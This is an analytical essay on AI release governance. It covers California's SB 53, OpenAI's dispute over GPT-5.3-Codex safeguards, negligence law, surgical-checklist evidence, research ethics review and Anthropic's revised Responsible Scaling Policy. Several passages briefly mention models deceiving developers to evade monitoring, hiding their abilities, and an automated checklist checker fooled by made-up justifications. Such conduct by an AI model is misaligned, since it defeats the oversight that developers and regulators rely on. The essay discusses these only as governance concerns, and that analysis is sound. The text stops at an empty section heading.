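People outside the company also need access to the record. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A clinic would find it much harder than a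 state government to obtain internal records, at least before filing a lawsuit.

Written policies also give critics a standard the company chose for itself. California alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public with assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. These allegations are easier to argue than a general claim that OpenAI should have been more careful, because the state can compare what the company promised with what it did. No court has ruled on them.

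People can answer for a decision without being punished for it. 250bpm describes a 1991 crash at Los Angeles airport that killed 35 people after controller Robin Lee Wascher cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting. She went back to the control tower and told her supervisor what she thought had happened. Nobody punished her. She testified at the public hearings, and investigators turned to faulty radar, poor visibility and controllers' distracting duties.

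The AI company has a good reason to be gentle with its engineer, because if it sacked him, the next engineer who noticed a mistake might keep quiet. That reason doesn't apply very well to the executives. They set the conditions in which he worked, so they are more like the people who ran the airport than like Wascher. And Wascher did answer for what happened, by explaining it in public to people who could ask questions, which is most of what accountability requires in Bovens's sense.

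### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

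The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. But the law doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require the company to name the person who accepts the risk.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The same limit applies to misleading statements about compliance and to failures to report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so the clinics could not, but employees who suffer retaliation for reporting certain dangers can bring their own cases (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*,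 2026).

This protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester would probably qualify, but the product manager might not. The tester's concern would also have to involve a breach of the act or a risk that meets its threshold for a catastrophe, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Cancelled appointments at forty clinics would almost certainly not meet that threshold.

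Even the Hugging Face attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

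The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company subject to the law's strictest duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The amendments also protected companies that made misleading statements in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

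### The incentive to promise less

The law punishes a company for breaking a promise but not for making a weak one. Suppose one developer promises to test its blocks with 3,000 independent attacks but completes only 2,000 before launch, while another promises 300 and completes them all. The first developer has much better evidence that its blocks work, but only it has broken the law, so its lawyers will probably advise it to promise fewer attacks next year.

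The company can make that change without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Readers would then see that the company had lowered its standard, and customers or journalists might object.

There is a decent argument for a law this light. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies while leaving the design of safety practices to the companies, which have much of the expertise. If legislators had set a required number of attacks in 2025, they might have chosen a useless number. On this view, the public can learn from weak frameworks, as long as the legislature acts on the lessons.

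Anthropic supported the bill, partly because developers would be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" or face penalties. It then published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Anthropic still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and leaves extra legal requirements out to keep it focused on the risks Anthropic prioritises most.

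Nathan Calvin, who works on state policy at the advocacy group Encode, criticised this arrangement in a post that thezvi summarised. He called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the policy and said it had no binding requirements for models that Anthropic uses internally. Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

A company that wants to experiment with ambitious safety goals may be more willing to write them down if missing a deadline doesn't break the law. But this also means that Anthropic's best-known promises may be the ones California can't enforce. The compliance framework is broader than the policy in at least one way, since Anthropic says it covers cyberattacks, for which the policy has no threshold.

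The separation may also be less complete than it looks. SB 53 defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which also seems to describe the Responsible Scaling Policy. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in, so Anthropic could still violate it by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy. No court seems to have considered the question.

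### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities. It claimed OpenAI had released the model without them.

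Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's answer that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could work alone for long periods. The company admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. Staff, including the Safety Advisory Group, judged that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said the model had "completed our full testing and governance process".

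The Midas Project wasn't satisfied. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures, while an earlier and less capable model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. The group argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release. Calvin thought the wording was clear.

OpenAI's interpretation has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to do damage on its own. But the company wrote the rule, decided what it meant, judged whether the model met the condition and then reported that the process was complete. A company that does all of this itself can honestly believe it followed its procedure and be wrong.

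Good faith might not be a full defense in court. SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the framework. If a judge thought the framework plainly required the safeguards, OpenAI might still be found in violation, though its good faith might reduce the fine.

No official finding seems to have followed by early December. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, but the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

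### Why the big lawsuits use older laws

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of its complaint cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state requested small fines of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

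Four days earlier, a group of advocacy organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The groups can't enforce SB 53, so the older law may be their best chance of getting a court order.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's "internal culture", and his complaint names the company and its foundation but no executive. Thompson distrusted this kind of collective blame, although it may be right if the state mainly wants to change how the company works. Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive in June, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

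New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Ziosi and colleagues write that California's law also inspired the Illinois law, SB 315. A developer in several states may end up following the strictest state's law in all of them, which would make a weak promise in California less useful.

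### Does following the procedure protect a company in court?

If the clinics sued the AI company for negligence, its completed checklist would help its defence but wouldn't settle the case. The court would have to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Following a careful procedure is evidence that it did, but the court could still find the procedure inadequate.

American judges have long held that following a practice shared by a whole industry doesn't by itself excuse a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed the weather forecasts and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tugs of the time carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that an entire trade could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company can't excuse a gap in its checklist by showing that other developers' checklists have the same gap.

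Hand later gave a formula for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, someone is negligent if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the company could have paid $300,000 to have a person check suspicious requests about old software. If break-ins at clinics had a 10% chance of causing $10 million in damage, the expected loss was $1 million, so the company should have paid for the checks.

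Courts don't usually work out negligence this precisely, but the formula resembles the comparison of benefit and harm that everyone could skip by following the company's checklist. So if the company doesn't weigh the clinics' losses before the release, a jury might do it afterwards.

Obeying SB 53 wouldn't be a complete defence either. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as a minimum, and a reasonable company may need to do more. SB 53 also leaves a developer's other legal duties in place.

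Breaking a procedure can hurt a company more than following it helps. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what care required. Breaching such rules doesn't automatically prove negligence, since a careful organisation may set itself a higher standard than the law does. But a jury may find the breach persuasive, which gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises.

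The clinics would also face problems that have little to do with the checklist. They would have to show that the company owed a duty of care to strangers who never used its model, and that the model made a real difference to criminals who might have broken in anyway. The company would argue that the criminals were the true cause. A court might answer that the blocks were meant to stop such criminals, but there are few precedents, and a small clinic may not be able to afford to bring a case.

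European law will soon make some of these claims easier. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, so a well-kept checklist is much less useful as a defence. The manufacturer can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But the directive compensates only individuals. A patient might have a claim if losing access to her records led to an injury, but the clinic could not claim for its cancelled appointments.

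## Do checklists and narrow remits improve decisions?

A completed checklist may help a company defend itself in court even if it didn't improve the decision. The best evidence on whether checklists work comes from surgery, where researchers can count deaths and infections. Checklists seem to help when people would otherwise forget a step or keep a worry to themselves. It is much less clear that a checklist, or a review with a narrow remit, helps people choose between things they value differently.

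### A checklist in eight hospitals

In 2007 and 2008, eight hospitals in eight countries tried a 19-item surgical checklist from the World Health Organization. The team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, they check for allergies, confirm that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour and count the sponges.

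*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had operations before their hospitals introduced a safety checklist with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% (roughly 56 deaths) to 0.8% (roughly 32), and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the checklist, because staff who used it in one operating room would have carried the habit into the next. Something other than the checklist may therefore have caused the improvement. Surgery might have been getting safer anyway, although the study lasted less than a year, which is little time for such a large change. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew they were being studied. The results held whether or not an observer was in the room, but staff would have known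 about the study in both cases.

The results from individual hospitals are mixed. At one, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist probably caused much of that drop, since well-timed antibiotics are known to prevent infections. At another hospital, staff already took all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and this figure barely changed, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7%. The introductions and briefings on the checklist may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams did them.

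### Why Ontario got a different result

From 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 of the province's hospitals adopted one. It covered more than 100,000 operations in each period, making it the largest of the 13 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

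The risk of death, adjusted for differences between the patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. The checklist may have saved some lives in Ontario, but it almost certainly didn't halve the death rate, and complications hardly changed.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Even in the original study, the death rate at hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

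Another possible explanation is that many staff in Ontario didn't really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued this in an editorial published with the results. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a nurse can tick every box after an operation even if the team never discussed the items. In the original study, by contrast, each hospital had a local leader, support from management, staff training and a report on its own weak points.

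Leape may well be right, but if poor use of the checklist explains every disappointing result, then no result could count as evidence against checklists.

Two other studies make his view more plausible. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme to introduce a checklist thoroughly. Between 2010 and 2013, their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84%, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. But hospitals that finish a voluntary safety programme were probably keener on safety already. A Norwegian trial avoided this problem by introducing the list to five surgical specialties in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1%, but that could have been chance.

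Later reviews haven't settled whether the surgical checklist reduces deaths and complications. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, examined three analyses that each pooled many studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but he rated confidence in their results "critically low", and most of the underlying studies were not experiments. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvement in complications after surgery. One of those studies covered more than 45,000 patients in 28 European countries and found no clear relationship within individual countries between checklist use and deaths.

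The surgical checklist probably prevents some complications when a team uses it properly, but its effect on deaths is uncertain. Requiring hospitals to adopt it may achieve little if nobody helps them use it. Ontario's experience may therefore be the better guide to what happens when a law requires AI companies to have a framework.

### Forgotten steps and disagreements

The surgical checklist guards against mistakes that everyone in the operating room already wants to avoid, such as leaving a sponge inside the patient.

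Some items on a release checklist are like this too. In the earlier example, an engineer loosened the model's blocks after an outside evaluator had tested them, and criminals then broke into 40 clinics. If the product manager had been required to confirm that nothing had changed since the outside test, she would probably have found the problem without having to agree with the engineer about how much risk the clinics should bear.

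The surgical checklist doesn't help anyone decide whether an operation is worth its risks. The team only confirms that the patient has consented, which takes a few seconds because the patient and the surgeon have already discussed those risks. A release checklist could likewise require the name of whoever accepted the risk to third parties, and an empty box would usefully show that nobody had accepted it. But nobody has discussed that risk with the clinics as the surgeon did with the patient, and filling in the box wouldn't require anyone to.

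Surgeons also find out fairly quickly whether their precautions worked. A release team might learn how many break-ins its model caused and prevented, but it couldn't tell from those numbers whether it was right to trade one group's safety for another's. A company can study its failures to improve a checklist of easily forgotten steps, but it can't improve its values in quite the same way because people will disagree about which decisions were failures.

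A checklist may distract people from a contested question if the items on it are easier to discuss. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it gave good test scores more weight than some expert testers' vague unease.

### Why ethics boards don't consider society

American universities have long used reviews with a deliberately narrow remit. Research on people usually needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB). These boards took their modern form after the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

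The federal rules are in the Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. But in the text that The Chicago School reproduces, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy.

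The clause doesn't include a reason, but there are some good ones. A board can stop a study, so if its members could consider where the findings might lead, those who disliked a policy could block research that might support it. Suppose economists want to test whether a welfare programme works. If they find that it doesn't, politicians may cut it, and board members will disagree about whether that would do harm or good. Board members would also have to predict how people will use a discovery decades later, which few people can do. A narrow remit keeps their attention on the participants, the people the researchers could most directly hurt.

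The rule is rather lopsided, however, because a board can count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but cannot count the harm that people might do with it. If a study would help both defenders and attackers to find flaws in software, the board could accept some risk to the volunteers because of the benefit to defenders, but it could not consider the benefit to attackers.

Much AI research never reaches a board because it is about algorithms rather than people. When people do take part, the board protects only them. Suppose a university pays 30 volunteers to try the flaw-finding model. The board would ask about their pay and privacy, but not about what would happen to the clinics if the university published the model. *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*, a post on the blog of PRIM&R, an association for people who work in research ethics, argues that such cases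 call into question whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

Boards may struggle even with subjects within their remit. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, complain that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, who treat it as a hurdle before the real work. They want reviewers to look at studies afterwards as well. A developer could do the same by reviewing a release after six months and listing the harms its checklist missed.

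### Stanford's second review

In 2020 Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to consider the harms that its IRB leaves out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, who include the review's founders, describe how it works with a university programme that funds AI research:

1. Applicants write a statement about the risks of their project to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also explain what they will do about those risks.
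2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it would like to fund on their merits.
3. At least two academics from different fields read each of these proposals and rate how worried they are, from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones.
4. The panel recommends a project for funding or asks the researchers to respond to its concerns, several times if necessary.
5. The programme releases the money once the review is over. The panel can recommend against a project, but the programme keeps the final decision.

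Early applicants often listed a risk and then argued it was unlikely. The organisers added the requirement for a plan so that researchers would reduce the risks and not just play them down.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for responses on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported every project. Researchers may have fixed the problems, or the panel may have been easy to satisfy, and the published cases contain some evidence for both.

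One large project aimed to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the software would neglect the pupils most likely to drop out and concentrate on those who were easiest to keep. The researchers committed to designing the system for classrooms with a teacher and to testing it with diverse groups of pupils, which affected what they would build.

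Another team was developing a noninvasive way to detect stress at work. The panel worried that oppressive employers and governments would use it. After a meeting, the researchers promised to explain in every paper about the project why their privacy protections mattered. These explanations may influence other engineers, but an employer who wanted to spy on staff could ignore them.

In the published version of the study, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the review had influenced their project's design. All of them were willing to go through it again. The survey was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 77%. A third of the projects didn't reply, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody measured what the researchers would have done without it.

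By November 2024 the review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute whose grants it began with. The panel most often raised concerns about bias, in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse, in 61%. Researchers planning an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised while writing their statement that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the panel for more help, although nobody had required them to.

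A company could copy the timing of this review. Stanford's panel reads a proposal before the researchers have spent the money, when the plan is easier to change. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies might attach a similar review to decisions about hiring. A review before a large training run might also work, since by launch day the company has already paid for the model. But the panel consisted of academics, and its organisers admit that leaving out the affected communities was an obvious limitation, so a company that copied it exactly would have experts speaking for the clinics.

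### Checklists for AI teams and authors

The best-known study of checklists inside AI companies is *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), by Michael Madaio and colleagues. They worked with 48 people from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for spotting unfairness in AI systems, with items for each stage from the first idea to after launch.

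Fairness at these companies often depended on a few employees who raised it on their own initiative. Participants thought a checklist could give these employees an accepted reason to speak up or slow down a launch, but feared that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking, especially where managers rewarded speed. Madaio and his co-authors concluded that a checklist has to fit into a team's existing work and needs support from the organisation.

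This sounds right and agrees with the surgical evidence. But the researchers reported what practitioners expected, and did not measure whether teams that used the list built fairer products.

Academic conferences have tried similar tools on a much larger scale. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the biggest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, including harmful ones. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders' instructions for similar statements in grant applications focus on public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm. NeurIPS did ask about harm, but later research found that authors varied a lot in how they discussed it.

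The conference replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Authors must complete it, but they may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. One question in recent versions is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing models or data that people could easily misuse. Authors with weak safeguards can honestly answer "yes", because the question is only whether the paper describes them.

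In 2024, researchers tried to make authors' checklist answers more reliable by offering an AI assistant to check them. Authors used it on 234 papers, and more than 70% of those surveyed said they would revise their paper or their answers. The researchers could also raise the assistant's scores by giving it made-up justifications, so an automated checker may give high scores to well-written answers even when the work behind them is poor.

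Under the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants used a checklist to declare the ethical issues they saw in their projects, and for many proposals at least two outside experts then looked for others (*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*). The experts' check matters because applicants had to write a fuller account only if they had declared an issue themselves.

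### What authors changed after an ethics flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on whether such reviews change AI research. Reviewers at ICLR, another large AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi and colleagues found 1,857 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 to later public versions, read both versions of each and recorded what had changed.

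| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that a reader could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The last group includes some valuable changes. Authors removed details that could identify people, sought consent, added safety tests or restricted access to their data.

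Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author told the researchers that peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers". By the next version, the original reviewers no longer had any influence, and new ones might not notice the same problem because usually only one reviewer on a panel had raised it.

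The 17% figure may understate how useful ethics flags are. Some authors may have abandoned a harmful project, which the study would have missed. Some flags were probably mistaken, so changing nothing was the right response. But authors might have made some of the 76 changes anyway, and the study didn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview accepted.

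This 17% isn't directly comparable with Stanford's 58%, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents while Stanford asked people for their opinions. Still, the two reviews differ in ways that probably matter. Stanford's researchers hadn't started their work and couldn't get their funding until they had been through the review, whereas ICLR's authors had finished most of their work and could submit it elsewhere.

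A release review at an AI company usually comes late, when the model already exists, but the developer can't withdraw the model and submit it to a different safety committee. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. A company could similarly show each release team the concerns that reviewers raised about the previous model and what the company did about them.

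### A study nobody has done

No published study seems to compare release decisions made with a safety framework to those made without one. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks on what the documents contain, and the experiments on delegation involved strangers dividing small sums of money.

There are too few AI releases to copy the design of the surgical studies. Suppose 1.5% of major releases led to serious harm and a framework halved that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 3,000 releases with the framework and 3,000 without it. Developers that write good frameworks probably differ from the others in many other ways, which would make any simple comparison misleading.

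An experiment with invented models would be much easier. Researchers could recruit about 180 people who review software or AI products for a living and give them all the same files on several imaginary models. They would assign each person at random to one of three groups:

- One group decides whether to release each model and gives reasons, without any framework.
- Another uses a typical framework, with thresholds and a checklist.
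- The last uses the same framework, but must also write down who bears the remaining risk, who accepts it and why.

Some files would contain a planted mistake, such as blocks that changed after the outside test. These files have a right answer, so the researchers could count how many people noticed the mistake. With 60 people in each group, they would probably detect a rise from 50% to 75% in the share who noticed.

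Other files would contain a contested value tradeoff, like the one between the banks and the clinics, instead of a mistake. The researchers couldn't mark these decisions right or wrong, but they could record whether each person mentioned the clinics. They could also show the written reasons to people who run clinics and to security staff at large firms, without revealing which study group wrote them, and ask whether the reasons dealt with their concerns. A reader might reasonably say yes and still dislike the decision.

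If people with the ordinary framework caught more planted mistakes but mentioned the clinics less often, a company would have a good reason to keep its checklist and hold a separate discussion of who bears the risk. If the extra questions didn't change the reasons people gave, that would be a reason not to add more items to the form.

The participants would know that no real launch depended on them, so they might be braver than a product manager with a deadline. A large developer could avoid this problem by testing a new checklist on its minor updates, which are far more common than new models. It could introduce the list to its product teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did, and keep all its existing safeguards in place. It would then count how many updates each team had to withdraw or repair within a month, and how many days the list added to each launch. The result would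 be trustworthy only if the company promised before the trial to publish it either way.

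## When is a binding rule better than judging each case?

With a binding rule, a company decides what it will do with a model before the model exists, and the people in charge can't drop the rule because they dislike the result. A promise to publish the result of a trial is likewise worth more if the company makes it before knowing the result. If the people in charge judge each case instead, they can use everything they know about the model, but the money its launch would bring in can also influence their decision.

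### The case for rules

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government doesn't want people to build houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. People expect it to pay anyway once the houses are up, so they build, and the government then has a good reason to pay. Each choice makes sense at the time, but the result is what the government wanted to avoid.

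By the time an AI model is ready for release, the company has spent the money, customers may be waiting and a competitor may be a month behind. Executives who consider each launch on its merits could sincerely find a good reason to go ahead every time. A rule adopted two years earlier can stop them, but only if breaking it would hurt the company more than following it. A rule the board can rewrite in an afternoon is closer to a statement of what the company hopes to do, although outsiders can at least see the change.

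Rules also let other people plan. A bank can decide how far to rely on a model if it knows what would make the developer withdraw it. And under a rule about who counts as a vetted partner, two similar hospitals get the same answer, even if only one has a contact at the company. But the rule may also hold different hospitals to the same requirement, such as having a security team that a small hospital can't afford.

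Employees who object to a launch may benefit most from a binding rule. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters advised against launching below 53°F, because the cold might stop rubber seals from working. One of them later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe. Their managers overruled them, a seal failed and seven people died. With a firm temperature limit, the engineers would only have had to show that the temperature was below it.

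The presidential commission on the Challenger accident reported in 1986 that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the booster seals, and that the booster manager had waived it for six flights in a row. The officials who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the waivers or the engineers' advice against launching. So a rule protects staff only if it is hard to waive, or if someone senior hears about every waiver.

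### The case for judgement

Rules miss new dangers because people write them with earlier models in mind. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, its policy had no threshold for hacking. A partial remedy is to hold back any model that designated staff think poses a serious danger the rules don't cover. This still relies on their judgement, but it makes holding back the default.

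People can also follow a rule's wording and miss its purpose. If a company must have an outside firm test its blocks, it could hire a cheap firm for a day and still comply. Judging each case doesn't necessarily prevent this, since an executive who can justify a one-day test to herself can probably justify skipping the test. But someone who has to defend the whole decision has a reason to keep thinking about the danger, while a team that only has to meet the rule may stop once it has done so.

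A rule can even reward people for not looking for problems. American law requires people who sell an older house to disclose any lead paint they know about, but not to test for it, so an owner who suspects there is some may prefer not to find out. A threshold that triggers burdensome requirements gives a developer a similar reason to run fewer tests or to interpret an ambiguous result generously. A rule can best counter this by requiring developers to treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise, so that skipping the tests leads to the same requirements as a bad result.

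The legal economist Louis Kaplow pointed out in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that precise rules take more work to write, while vague standards take more work to apply. Rules therefore save work when similar cases come up often. A fixed checklist suits a developer's many minor updates better than its few releases of models that can break into well-defended systems, since each of those models may be unlike the last.

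Suppose a rule is crude enough to give the wrong answer for 15 models out of 100. Executives judging each model would make 10 mistakes through lack of knowledge, plus more because of pressure to launch. If pressure adds 10 mistakes, the rule is better, with 15 mistakes against 20. If pressure adds 3, judgement is better, with 13 mistakes against 15. Nobody has measured these figures for AI companies. But pressure is probably greatest for a flagship model, which is also the kind of model a rule is most likely to fit badly, so it is hard to rely wholly on either rules or judgement.

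### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready, but version 3.0 of the policy removed the commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. But it also admitted that its thresholds hadn't worked as it had hoped. It had expected governments and other companies to act when a model crossed one. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models are available before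 such studies finish.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards it had been heading towards. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to achieve, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

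Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), defended it in a blog post. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, he stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken and said that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. He acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally.

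Anthropic also argues that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This could have given the public a misleading picture of the danger.

This argument is good when nobody can meet the requirement. If a company can continue only by finding that a threshold has not been crossed, its staff will be under enormous pressure to reach that finding. The argument is weaker when the company can afford the required safeguards. Anthropic says that when it wasn't sure whether a model had passed a threshold, it took precautions anyway, at reasonable cost.

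Reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold doesn't completely remove the incentive to judge that a model falls short of it, either. Three months after dropping the promise, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological weapons and then judged that its next model fell short of the new wording, even though crossing it would not have forced a pause. A company may still want to avoid bad publicity, or may believe that its model isn't that dangerous. It would help more if someone without a stake in the launch decided whether the model had crossed the threshold.

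Critics worried mainly that recklessness would be less embarrassing without the promise. Williams and Freund argue that under the promise, deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a pause would have credibly signalled that the danger was serious. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies going ahead won't get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

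Some people also felt misled. The old policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones, so the promise had always been conditional. Many readers took it as binding, and Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct them.

They came to think better of the change as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to be honest than to keep a promise nobody would follow. But they thought the company should have gone further with commitments that don't depend on what competitors do, such as promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

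Anthropic said it was changing the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is fairer than waiting until a particular model failed the test, and its explanation was unusually frank. But the timing is also roughly what Kydland and Prescott would predict, since a promise that has demanded little so far is easiest to give up just before it becomes hard to keep. The episode mainly shows that a developer is only loosely bound by a rule it can rewrite itself.

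### When a competitor is less careful

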